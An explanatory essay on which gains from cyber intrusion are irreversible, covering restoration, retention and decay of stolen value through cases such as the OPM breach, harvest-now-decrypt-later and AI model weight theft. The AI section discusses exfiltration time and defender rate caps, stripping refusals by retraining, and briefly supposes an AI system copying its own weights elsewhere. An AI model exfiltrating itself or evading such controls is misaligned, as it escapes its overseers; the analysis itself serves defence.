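# Which gains from cyber intrusion are irreversible

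## What makes a gain from an intrusion irreversible?

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, whatever the intruder then does with it. Criminals break into systems for money, intelligence services for secrets, and armed forces to disable an enemy's equipment or to be ready to do so. A victim that discovers an intrusion has to remove the intruder and every means of return (eviction) and bring the system back to its earlier working state (restoration). The restoration time is how long the second step takes. A gain is irreversible if neither eviction nor restoration takes it away from the intruder.

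Some gains clearly do not meet that definition. For example, a website flooded with bogus requests works again soon after the requests stop. A foreign intelligence service's knowledge of a document it has read clearly does meet the definition, because nobody can make the service forget it. Many other cases are harder to classify, either because the victim can repair the damage only slowly and at great expense, or because what the intruder keeps loses value every month.

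### What an intruder can do

*Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a 2009 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, compares a computer to a locked file cabinet. An intruder needs a vulnerability (a lock that is easy to pick) and access to it (a cabinet in a Washington office is easier to reach than one on the International Space Station). Whatever the intruder does after picking the lock is the payload. The report's examples are destroying the papers and altering some of them. An intruder could also copy the papers and close the drawer, or ignore them and use the cabinet for something else.

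The committee called copying "cyberexploitation" and reserved "cyberattack" for actions that alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy. Both require a vulnerability and access, and technically they differ only in the payload, so a victim who finds an intruder may be unable to tell a spy from a saboteur. The copied material might be a customer list, a missile design or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

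Alteration can do harm while everything seems to work. If an army plans its deployments from a database, a few changed entries would send the troops too much of one supply and too little of another. Destruction ranges from deleting files to wrecking machines. Wrecking machines usually requires access to an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and breakers. An intruder may also steal computing services by running programs on the victim's processors. The committee remarked that this makes the system more available, though to the wrong party. Intruders may also move the victim's money or leave an implant, which is hidden code or hardware that lets them return or act later.

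An attacker's gain from an intrusion is whatever the attacker has, or can do, because of it. The victim's loss is whatever the victim no longer has, whether or not the attacker now has it. When a burglar steals a silver spoon, the gain and the loss are the same object, but with data they can differ. An intruder who wipes a research archive may cause an enormous loss and gain nothing. An intruder who copies the archive instead gains all of its contents, while the victim keeps every file and loses only exclusive possession of them.

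If an intruder is racing the victim to the same discovery, wiping the victim's archive helps the intruder even though the intruder acquires nothing. The attacker's gain therefore has to include a better position relative to a damaged rival. An intruder with no stake in the race gets no such advantage from wiping the archive.

### Three tests

Three questions sort the cases:

- The restoration test: can the victim restore the earlier state, and in what time and at what cost?
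- The retention test: does the attacker still hold anything after eviction?
- The decay test: how fast does what the attacker holds lose value?

Restoration concerns the victim's loss, while retention and decay concern the attacker's gain. An attacker can "hold" information, money, a way back in or an improved position, as the term is used here. Any gain the attacker still holds after eviction and restoration is irreversible, however little it is worth. The decay test then determines how long it matters.

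### Restoring the earlier state

The National Research Council committee took reversibility to mean that the target is "restored to the operating condition that existed prior to the attack". By that definition, it considered the direct effects of kinetic attack (bombs, missiles and other physical force) hard to reverse, because somebody has to rebuild. The direct effects of a cyberattack are often "highly reversible on a short time scale". Reloading a damaged operating system from a backup may take a few minutes. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with bogus requests, leaves nothing to repair once the attacker stops.

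The committee inferred that an attacker who wants a lasting effect may have to strike repeatedly, much as an air force has to keep bombing an airstrip to keep it closed, and that each strike shows the victim's administrators which path to block next. The US Department of Defense has a similar expectation in its doctrine, which describes attacks on a target's availability "by a specified level for a specified time" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*). In *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, Johansmeyer (2023) goes further and treats cyber effects as generally short-lived. He contrasts a US fuel pipeline that was working again within five days of a cyberattack with a Ukrainian wind farm that was still out of service nine months after a missile strike.

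But the committee's comparison covers only direct effects, meaning those on the attacked computer itself. The committee thought indirect effects, which are those on the equipment the computer controls and the people who rely on it, were almost always more consequential and often the whole purpose of the attack. It also judged them "generally not reversible". For example, if an attacker disrupts the computer that controls a generator, technicians may fully restore the computer, but reloading software will not repair a generator that has meanwhile overheated and destroyed itself. The comparison also leaves out copying, which the committee had classed as exploitation.

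Confidence in data is also slow to restore. Once administrators find that someone has deliberately corrupted one database, they have reason to doubt the rest. They can keep working with data they do not trust or spend enormous effort checking all of it.

Neil Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, treated reversibility as something to design for. Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted armed forces to use attacks that the attacker could undo easily and the victim could not, and described four ways of building them:

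- Encryption: the attacker encrypts the victim's programs or data with a key that only the attacker knows, and decrypts them when hostilities end.
- Obfuscation: the attacker scrambles a program by a recorded recipe, for instance by swapping two blocks of code, adding 13 to every byte and putting junk on the end. Carrying out the inverse steps in reverse order repairs it.
- Withholding: the attacker sits on the line between the victim and its correspondents, holds back chosen messages and stores them for later delivery. Orders going down a chain of command might stop while reports going up still pass.
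- Deception: the attacker damages no data and makes the victim's machines show false error messages, then reveals the trick.

A neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the decryption key, so neither side would need to trust the other. Rowe hoped that states would have reasons to prefer such weapons, such as the prospect of paying lower reparations. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of any of the four.

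Its account of the obstacles is more useful here than its designs. Victims who try to restore from backup must first work out what the attacker changed, which is difficult in a complex system, and they need trained staff who may not be available. Partly restoring a scrambled program can be worse than not restoring it at all, because it may overwrite one half of a swapped pair. An attack can also become harder to reverse over time. The victim may cut its internet connections, which prevents the attacker from making the planned repairs, or load the wrong backups and end up with incompatible modules. Even the deceptive attack, the mildest of the four, may make people distrust their computers for a long time.

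Rowe's most important point is that time lost during an attack cannot be recovered. In August 2008, as Russian forces invaded Georgia, attackers flooded Georgian government and news websites, and later those of banks and schools. The sites were fairly simple to repair once the flooding stopped, but Rowe counted some of the damage as permanent "because of lost opportunities during the denial of service". The government could not use its sites to tell citizens what to do during the attack, and a warning posted after the danger has passed is useless. In the extreme case of a hospital patient on a computer-controlled respirator, a short delay can kill. Rowe put no figure on the Georgian losses, but the reasoning holds for any outage, because restoring a system does not recover what its owner would have done with it in the meantime.

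The 2012 edition of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced by NIST, the US standards agency, offered a rough scale of recoverability for everyday use. Recovery is "regular" when its duration is predictable with existing resources, "supplemented" when it is predictable with additional resources, and "extended" when it is unpredictable and the victim needs outside help. The last grade is "not recoverable", and the guide's example is sensitive data that an intruder has taken and posted publicly. The first three grades describe the work of repair. The example is unrecoverable because other people now have the data, even though the data itself may need no repair.

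### What the attacker keeps

NIST advised against using limited resources on prolonged handling of a breach of confidentiality, unless the effort goes into preventing the next one. *Keeping Private Data Confidential*, a textbook passage published by O'Reilly, explains that such a breach "cannot be undone" because there is no way to remove what people have seen from their memory. This is right about retention, but the information people retain may be worth nothing in a year.

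A theft of money is easier to reverse than the copying of a file. Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, argued that the financial system is secure mainly because people can undo almost any transaction. When a bank successfully reverses a fraudulent transfer, it takes the money from the thief and restores it to the victim in one step. No single step does both for a copied file, because returning one copy leaves any others in place.

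Whether an intruder keeps a gain also depends on whether the defender has evicted them, and restored systems are weak evidence of that. Google engineers writing on recovery distinguish attacks from ordinary outages partly because the attacker may still be active during repairs. An implant in firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips, survives reinstalling the operating system, so the machine can look restored and still be open to the intruder. In a supply-chain compromise, an intruder alters a product or update that many organisations install, and each organisation must then evict the intruder separately.

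An implant that has done nothing yet is still a gain. The National Research Council committee noted that the attacker might reasonably think no attack has taken place until the planted code causes damage, while the victim might reasonably date the attack from the planting, when the attacker acquired the ability to cause damage. The retention test should use the victim's date, because the attacker's gain includes what the attacker can do.

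### How fast the value falls

The shelf life of stolen information is the time for which it stays more useful to its holder than what others can obtain legitimately. A secret may lose value because others discover the same thing, because the owner publishes it or because the world it describes changes. A simple way to picture the decline is

V(t) = V0 × (1/2)^(t/h)

where V0 is the value of the information to the thief on the day of the theft, V(t) is its value after a time t, and h is the time in which the value halves. If a stolen design is worth $8 million at first and h is two years, it is worth $4 million after two years, $2 million after four and $1 million after six. If h is only six months, the $8 million has shrunk to $500,000 after two years.

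By this formula the value never reaches zero, so a shelf life needs a cut-off. Let c be what it costs the thief to use the information. Exploiting it stops being worthwhile when V(t) falls to c, which happens at t = h × log2(V0/c). If V0 is $8 million, c is $1 million and the half-life h is two years, that takes six years. Doubling the initial value to $16 million adds one half-life, or two years, while doubling h doubles the whole period. On these assumptions, the half-life can affect the shelf life more than the initial value does.

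The formula is an illustration, not a measured law. Real secrets often lose their value all at once, and some gain value for a while before losing it.

### One intrusion, three losses

Suppose an intruder breaks into a company that makes industrial pumps. The intruder copies the company's password file and the design of an unreleased pump, and wipes forty servers before leaving. The company has good backups of all forty.

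An intruder who copies a company's password file keeps the copy after eviction, so the gain is irreversible in the strict sense. But the company can restore the secrecy of its passwords in a day by making every employee choose a new one. The copy then loses almost all its value, except for whatever the intruder can do with passwords that employees also used elsewhere. Because this loss happens on the day of the reset, a smooth half-life describes it badly.

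An intruder who steals a company's pump design keeps it. The company has nothing to repair, and no amount of money can make it the design's sole holder again. How long the design stays valuable to the intruder depends on events outside the network. Once the pump is on sale, any competitor can buy one and take it apart, so the stolen drawings contain much less that others cannot get.

Suppose an intruder wipes a company's servers, and the company restores them from backups in three days with some overtime. The intruder has none of the data, so he holds nothing that could lose value over time. But the deadline for a ten-year supply contract fell on the second day, and the company missed it and lost the contract to a competitor. If the intruder was working for that competitor, the wiping produced a gain that restoring the servers does not reverse. The company would have lost just as much if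 the intruder had been a bored vandal, but the vandal would have gained nothing.

The contract is also a different kind of advantage from the design. The stolen design gives its holder a temporary lead over a rival, which would shrink to nothing if neither side used it. The contract is a lasting advantage because it persists after the lead that produced it has ended. The competitor's lead lasted three days, and the contract runs for ten years.

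Intrusions produce five main kinds of gain, and the difficult question is different for each.

| Kind of gain | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Copied secrets | How long do they stay more useful to the thief than what others can obtain legitimately? |
| Destroyed data | Did a usable copy survive, and who benefits while the victim rebuilds? |
| Broken machines | How long does the victim need to repair or replace them? |
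| Implants | How can the victim know that none is left? |
| Stolen money and computing power | Can anyone recover them before the intruder has used them? |

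## Which stolen secrets keep their value?

A copied file is an irreversible gain, but it may be worth very little. An intruder can keep last year's passwords and a list of last year's informants forever, but only the passwords are easy for the victim to change.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A thief can keep copies of a file in any number of places. If the police arrest him and seize his laptop, they can wipe it, but they cannot find out whether he sent the file to someone the night before.

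A thief cannot prove that he has deleted a stolen file, because he could offer the same evidence if he had kept another copy. A victim who pays for deletion therefore gets only a promise. A gang that wants future victims to pay may have some reason to keep that promise, but the victim cannot check and has to plan as if a copy still exists.

### What the victim can change

If the victim cannot take the copy back, the remaining option is to make it out of date.

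Passwords and encryption keys are the easiest stolen secrets to make worthless, because their owner can replace them. Keys that protected past messages can be an exception. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) describes an older mode of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in which the secret for every session is encrypted with the server's one long-term key. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later steals that key can read all of it, and replacing the key protects only future traffic. Newer versions create a temporary key for each session, a property called forward secrecy, so stealing the long-term key does not reveal earlier sessions.

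Plans are harder to change. An army can move a supply depot and a company can rewrite a bid, but both presumably chose the best plan they had, so changing it takes time and money and leaves them with a worse one. Close to a deadline, they may not have time to change it. Most plans, though, stop being secret anyway once their owners carry them out.

Fingerprints, dates of birth, medical histories and messages already sent cannot change, but the victim can sometimes change how other people use them. If a building's locks accept fingerprints, the owner can switch to cards so that a stolen print no longer opens the doors. But the print still identifies the person it came from. Similarly, a bank can stop accepting a date of birth as proof of identity, although it remains the customer's date of birth.

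### The theft of US personnel records

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, and in 2015 it also handled background checks for security clearances. In June and July of that year, it disclosed that intruders had copied both kinds of records. According to *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, they took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees and background-investigation data on 21.5 million people. They also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

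Background investigators look for anything in an applicant's past that someone could use for blackmail. A foreign intelligence service that steals their files gets a collection of weaknesses it would otherwise have to discover person by person. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency (NSA), called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", Inverse reported. He did not think the theft would end American human intelligence work, but he called it a significant blow.

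The subtitle of the committee's report put the damage to national security at "more than a generation". The stolen data could plausibly stay useful for that long. Someone who was 25 in 2015 could still be working for the government in 2055, with the same relatives, early history and fingerprints. A border agency with access to the stolen prints could in principle recognise an intelligence officer travelling under a false name.

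But these were judgements about what the files would make possible. The key findings that the House Oversight Committee published with the report were that the agency could have prevented the theft, ignored repeated warnings from its inspector general, and misled the public about the extent of the damage. They include no count of exposed agents or abandoned operations. The evidence for lasting possession of the files is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much harm the theft caused.

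The government offered the people affected identity-theft protection. OPM spent $20 million on a contract for the first 4.2 million people. A wider arrangement, estimated at $500 million, gave the 21.5 million three years of cover, which Congress then extended to ten. Such services help when a criminal opens a bank account in someone else's name, but not when a foreign intelligence service has a record of an official's old affair. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* suggested that nobody should use the stolen fingerprints for authentication again. That would make them useless as credentials, but they could still be used to identify people.

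### Recording traffic now to read it later

Some data is useless when it is stolen but becomes useful later. The main example is encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper cannot yet read. Security specialists call storing it "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA has warned that attackers already do this, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

Two computers usually communicate privately by first agreeing on a shared key, using a public-key method such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. They then encrypt the conversation with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key at both ends. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best known attack on a common size of RSA key would take an ordinary computer about 2^112 operations, or roughly 5 followed by 33 zeros. A large enough quantum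 computer could find the key far faster with a method that Peter Shor discovered in 1994. Symmetric ciphers with long keys would remain secure, so an eavesdropper targets the opening exchange, storing it with the conversation until a quantum computer can break it.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested whether an eavesdropper who has recorded encrypted traffic needs anything besides a quantum computer to read it. They recorded sessions in four widely used protocols on a test machine. Since nobody has a suitable quantum computer, they altered the software to save the private keys that one would compute. Their program used those keys to recover the plain text from the recordings in every case. They also found that keeping the recordings is cheap, since the cost of large-scale storage has fallen by about 95% since 2010. Their figures exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic, which requires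 a cable tap, a cooperative internet provider or access to a server. A cable tap leaves no trace in the victim's own systems, so there may be no intruder for the victim to remove.

Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret and z the number of years until the machine exists. A message recorded today is at risk if

x > z

An organisation that needs y years to replace its encryption will go on sending vulnerable messages until then. The last of these is at risk if

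x + y > z

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer, proposed this second rule. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) expresses it as a deadline, calculated by subtracting the period of secrecy from the date the machine arrives. For example, if a diplomatic cable must stay secret for 25 years and the machine arrives in 2035, the deadline was 2010. Someone who recorded a vulnerable cable after that date will be able to read it while it still needs to be secret.

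Nobody knows z. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by Mosca and Marco Piani, draws on a survey of 26 experts and estimates the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen. Google has warned that one could arrive as soon as 2029, according to ITPro's *Google just revised its 'Q-Day' timeline*.

Official migration dates give some values for y. Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires US federal agencies to use quantum-resistant key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030, with separate arrangements for national security systems. The deadline for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is a year later. Putting key exchange first makes sense because an attacker can record a key exchange now and extract the secret once a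 quantum computer is able to break it, but can't use that computer to forge signatures until it exists.

NIST allows more time for other uses. In the roadmap it completed in October 2026, it discourages the old public-key methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, as Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reported. The UK also aims to finish switching by 2035, and the EU wants critical infrastructure to switch by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*.

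The table shows how long a recorded message would stay unreadable if its sender still used the old methods. All dates are at the end of the year.

| Machine arrives | Message sent in 2026 | Message sent in 2030 | Message sent in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| 2035 | 9 years | 5 years | 0 years |
| 2040 | 14 years | 10 years | 5 years |

If the machine arrives in 2035, the last vulnerable message sent by an agency that meets the 2030 deadline will have stayed secret for five years. That is long enough for a contract bid but far too short for a medical record. If the machine arrives in 2029, both deadlines are too late. The deadlines may also slip, since NIST notes that similar changes have taken 10 to 20 years.

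Estimates of the required size of the quantum computer have fallen quickly. An older estimate for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key was about 20 million physical qubits, the machine's basic hardware units, running for eight hours. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, puts the requirement for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key at about half a million physical qubits. The researchers withheld the details of their circuits, but an independent team published a construction with similar resource requirements in June 2026.

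Designs that assume different hardware need still fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates about 102,000 qubits and 97 days for the RSA key. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and just over three days, assuming that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs. Existing machines are well short of these requirements. IBM's chip of late 2025 had 120 qubits, and laboratories have controlled a few thousand atoms, as ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized* noted.

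A quantum computer's running time matters as much as its arrival date. With forward secrecy, the owner of an archive has to break each session separately. The atomic design would need about 10 days for an elliptic-curve key, so one machine could open only some 36 sessions a year, and its owner would have to choose them carefully. At ten minutes a key, which is closer to Google's estimate, it could open over 50,000 a year. The older mode of TLS lacks forward secrecy, so a single run of 97 days could open every session recorded under one server's RSA key.

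How worried an organisation should be therefore depends mostly on how long its data must stay secret. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) measures both ordinary and quantum risks as money lost per year of delay, and applies this measure to four public systems using assumed figures. Allowing for later decryption changed the order of fixes only where data had to stay secret for decades. Quantum-resistant key exchange can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, but it is making new traffic safer. By late 2025, it covered over half of the human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

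### Do stolen designs produce equal weapons?

A spy can use a medical record simply by reading it. A stolen aircraft design is harder to use, because somebody has to build the aircraft. (The weights of an AI model are different again, since a thief with enough hardware can run them as they are.)

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the idea that poorer countries enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what richer ones have paid to invent. American officials have often assumed that most of a technology's value lies in its design. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, warned that cyber-espionage could bring about the greatest transfer of wealth in history. Andrea and Mauro Gilli quoted him in The Washington Post to disagree, basing their case on the longer 2019 paper.

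Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought* and challenged Britain's superiority at sea. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters, although it had far better means of stealing designs. The Gillis' explanation is that weapons have become enormously more complex. The knowledge needed to make a complex weapon work is spread among thousands of engineers who learned it by solving problems together, and much of it is never written down. A drawing may show the shape of a turbine blade but not how earlier blades cracked, so a copier who has to use a different alloy can't learn from it which of those failures to expect.

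Small errors are enough to spoil the result. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis gave 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively low error rate for software. At that rate, a million lines contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on several million lines. Engineers have to find and fix these defects through long testing, which the Gillis believe has no shortcut. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in an aircraft that has only one engine. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis reported that China lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software, and pointed to problems with the J-15, an older-generation carrier-based fighter.

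This evidence shows only that theft had not produced equal fighters by 2019. Nobody can directly observe how much worse Chinese fighters would have been without the theft. If China has since caught up in some of these fields, that would not show how much the theft helped, because its engineers have also had years to learn from their own work.

Theft has clearly saved time in other cases. The Gillis themselves accept in *Military Technology* (2019) that Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union narrowed the gap with more advanced states through imitation, industrial espionage and reverse engineering. The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known example. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device, tested in 1949, followed it closely. Historians commonly estimate that this saved one or two years. The Soviet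 Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people, but its physicists were good enough to use what they received. The Gillis argue that these successes came when weapons were simpler.

MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) is harder for the Gillis to dismiss, because it concerns modern China. MITRE, a US research organisation that works for the government, says China's armed forces spend most of their technical effort absorbing foreign inventions, and credits this strategy with much of their progress. The strategy combines theft with reverse engineering, buying foreign systems and drawing on civilian industry, so the paper does not show how much theft alone contributed. Robert Farley, replying to the Gillis in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), thought that arms sales and licensed production might spread technology more effectively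 than the cyber-espionage that worries Western analysts.

Farley's point fits the Gillis' theory, because under a production licence foreign engineers come to the factory and show people what the drawings leave out. But it also suggests the best reply to the Gillis, which is that a thief need not rely on files alone. A country that also buys engines, hires experienced engineers and runs its own test programmes can get much more out of a stolen design than one that has only the design. If such a country is ten years behind a rival and the files save it three years of failed experiments, the theft has cut the gap to seven years, even though the country has not built an equal aircraft.

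A thief can use a stolen aircraft design without knowing how to build the aircraft. An air-defence engineer, for example, could search the files for the angles from which radar detects it best. The owner can adjust tactics and replace some electronics, but changing the shape of a whole fleet is so expensive that the information might stay useful for as long as the aircraft flies.

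## What does a thief keep after stealing an AI model?

A thief who copies the weights of an AI model has the finished product, unlike one who copies the drawings of a jet engine and still has to build it. When run on suitable chips, the copy has the same skills and faults as the developer's model.

RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why this file deserves special protection. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing time, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is far cheaper. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, which comes to less than $7 for a million words. A thief who steals the file pays only to run the model, not to train it.

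### A copy the developer cannot recall

Most customers use a leading model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can screen requests, refuse some of them, block a customer, and replace the model with a corrected version overnight. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can run it unobserved, duplicate it, sell it and train it further. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, but further training can weaken or remove the refusals.

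Nothing like a password reset can make the stolen copy useless. The developer can train a better model, but the stolen one will go on working as well as it did on the day of the theft. (Someone who steals a customer's login, by contrast, can use the model only until the developer blocks the account.)

The theft may also make the product the developer still sells easier to attack. A thief who studies the file in private may find an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. The same input will probably work on the developer's hosted version until the developer retrains the model.

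The thief's exclusive hold on the file is also easy to lose. Anyone who buys a copy can pass it on, and once somebody publishes it, the thief has no advantage over other people who are willing to use a stolen model.

### What the file leaves out

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills a file of about one terabyte. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file takes at least 13 chips, and doing the computing takes a few more. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, so stolen weights are more immediately useful to a small team of hackers than to a firm that wants to take the developer's customers. An AI system that copied its own weights to other machines would need the same hardware.

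The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. RAND considered this a small obstacle because the architecture contains much less information than the weights, more employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights file.

The thief can adapt the stolen model and may learn something from it about how the developer made it, but building a successor requires a new training run. The training data, the training software and the people who wrote that software stay with the developer. When the developer finishes its next model, the thief will fall behind unless it steals that one too.

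### How long the copying takes

If a model has N parameters of b bits each, and data leaves the developer's network at r bits per second, copying the weights takes

t = N × b / r

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

RAND said the size of the file helps the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice or prevent. A developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which can help even if theft remains possible. At 1 megabit per second, copying the model takes three months, so the developer has that long to notice, and the model is older by the time the thief has all of it. At half that rate, the copying takes about 185 days. If anyone can download an equally good model by then, the thief has gained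 very little.

Compressing a model's weights makes them easier to steal over a network (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*). Other researchers have proposed automatic checks on what a model's servers send out, which would slow the copying. Neither compression nor these checks would make much difference to an insider, who can carry a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive.

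### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of September 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of one of its frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. But in 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a frontier model had been "irreversibly leaked". Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and in March 2023 somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a similar leak, which it blamed on an employee of an early customer. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break in.

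These cases are a poor guide to how often intruders succeed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and a developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

The strength of the attackers that developers could stop might be a better guide. RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior or security staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five numbered classes by the resources they could put into a single operation. It also defined five security levels, each of which should stop the class of attackers with the same number.

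| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, at top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

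Level 3 also covers insiders, who have less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access. The definition of level 5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels, which describe systems that likely stop the attackers they cover. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

Suppose a state would otherwise spend $200 million to train a comparable model, and a level 4 operation to steal one costs $10 million. The operation is worth trying if its chance of success is above 10/200, or 5%. The real threshold is higher because this calculation leaves out possible retaliation and what the state would have learned by training the model itself. Even so, a developer that can stop only criminal syndicates would be an attractive target.

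There is little public evidence of which level developers have reached. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, suggests that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that the lowest levels require. This is an informed guess, because the report describes what each level demands and did not audit any developers. It judges that a company could reach level 3 while still looking like an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on employees' travel, and some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

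### Stealing the know-how

The follow-up study is about algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. They include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with weights, which give a thief an immediately usable capability. An insight doesn't give the thief a working model, but the thief can apply it to every model trained afterwards.

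Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A company that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it in 2017 could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable, even though the theft itself would not have given it a model to run.

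The thief needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from the theft. This resembles the Gillis' argument about fighter aircraft, although some AI techniques are much easier to pass on than the knowledge behind a jet engine. A thief who cannot use an insight might still sell it to someone who can.

One way to measure an insight is by how much computing it saves. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If an insight cuts the computing needed by a factor g, it is worth about

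8 × log2(g) months

of ordinary progress in efficiency. An insight that halves the requirement is worth eight months, and one that cuts it to a quarter is worth sixteen. The trend is an average over many techniques and may not have continued at the same rate, so these are rough figures.

Suppose a thief has a tenth of the developer's computing power, and the developer has an insight that halves the computing needed for training. Stealing the insight raises the amount of training the thief can do from the equivalent of a twentieth of the developer's to a tenth. The remaining gap is due entirely to hardware, which the theft doesn't change.

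If later discoveries add to a stolen insight that halves the computing needed to train a model, instead of replacing it, the thief keeps that saving with each new model. Stolen weights stay the same while everyone else's models improve. For a thief who can train large models, a good insight may therefore be worth more in the long run than any single set of weights.

Insights are also much harder to guard than weights. Some of the best ideas in AI fit on a page of 3,000 characters, which is about 24,000 bits, over 300 million times smaller than the terabyte of weights. Participants in RAND's research thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all large language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can keep all its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers have to discuss their ideas to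 do their work.

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to see how insights could escape. Twenty experts on security and AI took part, ten in person and ten by sending in contributions. They judged which attackers could carry out which attacks and which defences would stop them. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find where the proposed security levels were too weak or too strong. The researchers also held follow-up interviews and searched the literature.

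The result was a list of 44 attack vectors, which are individual techniques that an attacker might combine. Most come from the 2024 study, but six are new, including getting employees to talk about their work, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting or coaxing people who know the secret.

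Twenty people judged what thieves could feasibly do, which doesn't show what thieves have done. In one prominent case, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that an insight can stop giving an advantage when someone finds a better technique or discovers the same one independently. They think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. How long it lasts depends largely on whether outsiders can recognise the idea from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, became obvious to competitors as soon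 as they could use one.

### When can anyone download a model as good?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. For many purposes, stolen weights stop giving their holder an advantage once one of these open models is equally good. The lag between the best closed models and the open models that match them is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how long the advantage lasts.

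The LLaMA leak is an early example. In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2, a better model that most businesses could use legally. People who had the leaked file kept it but had little reason to use it.

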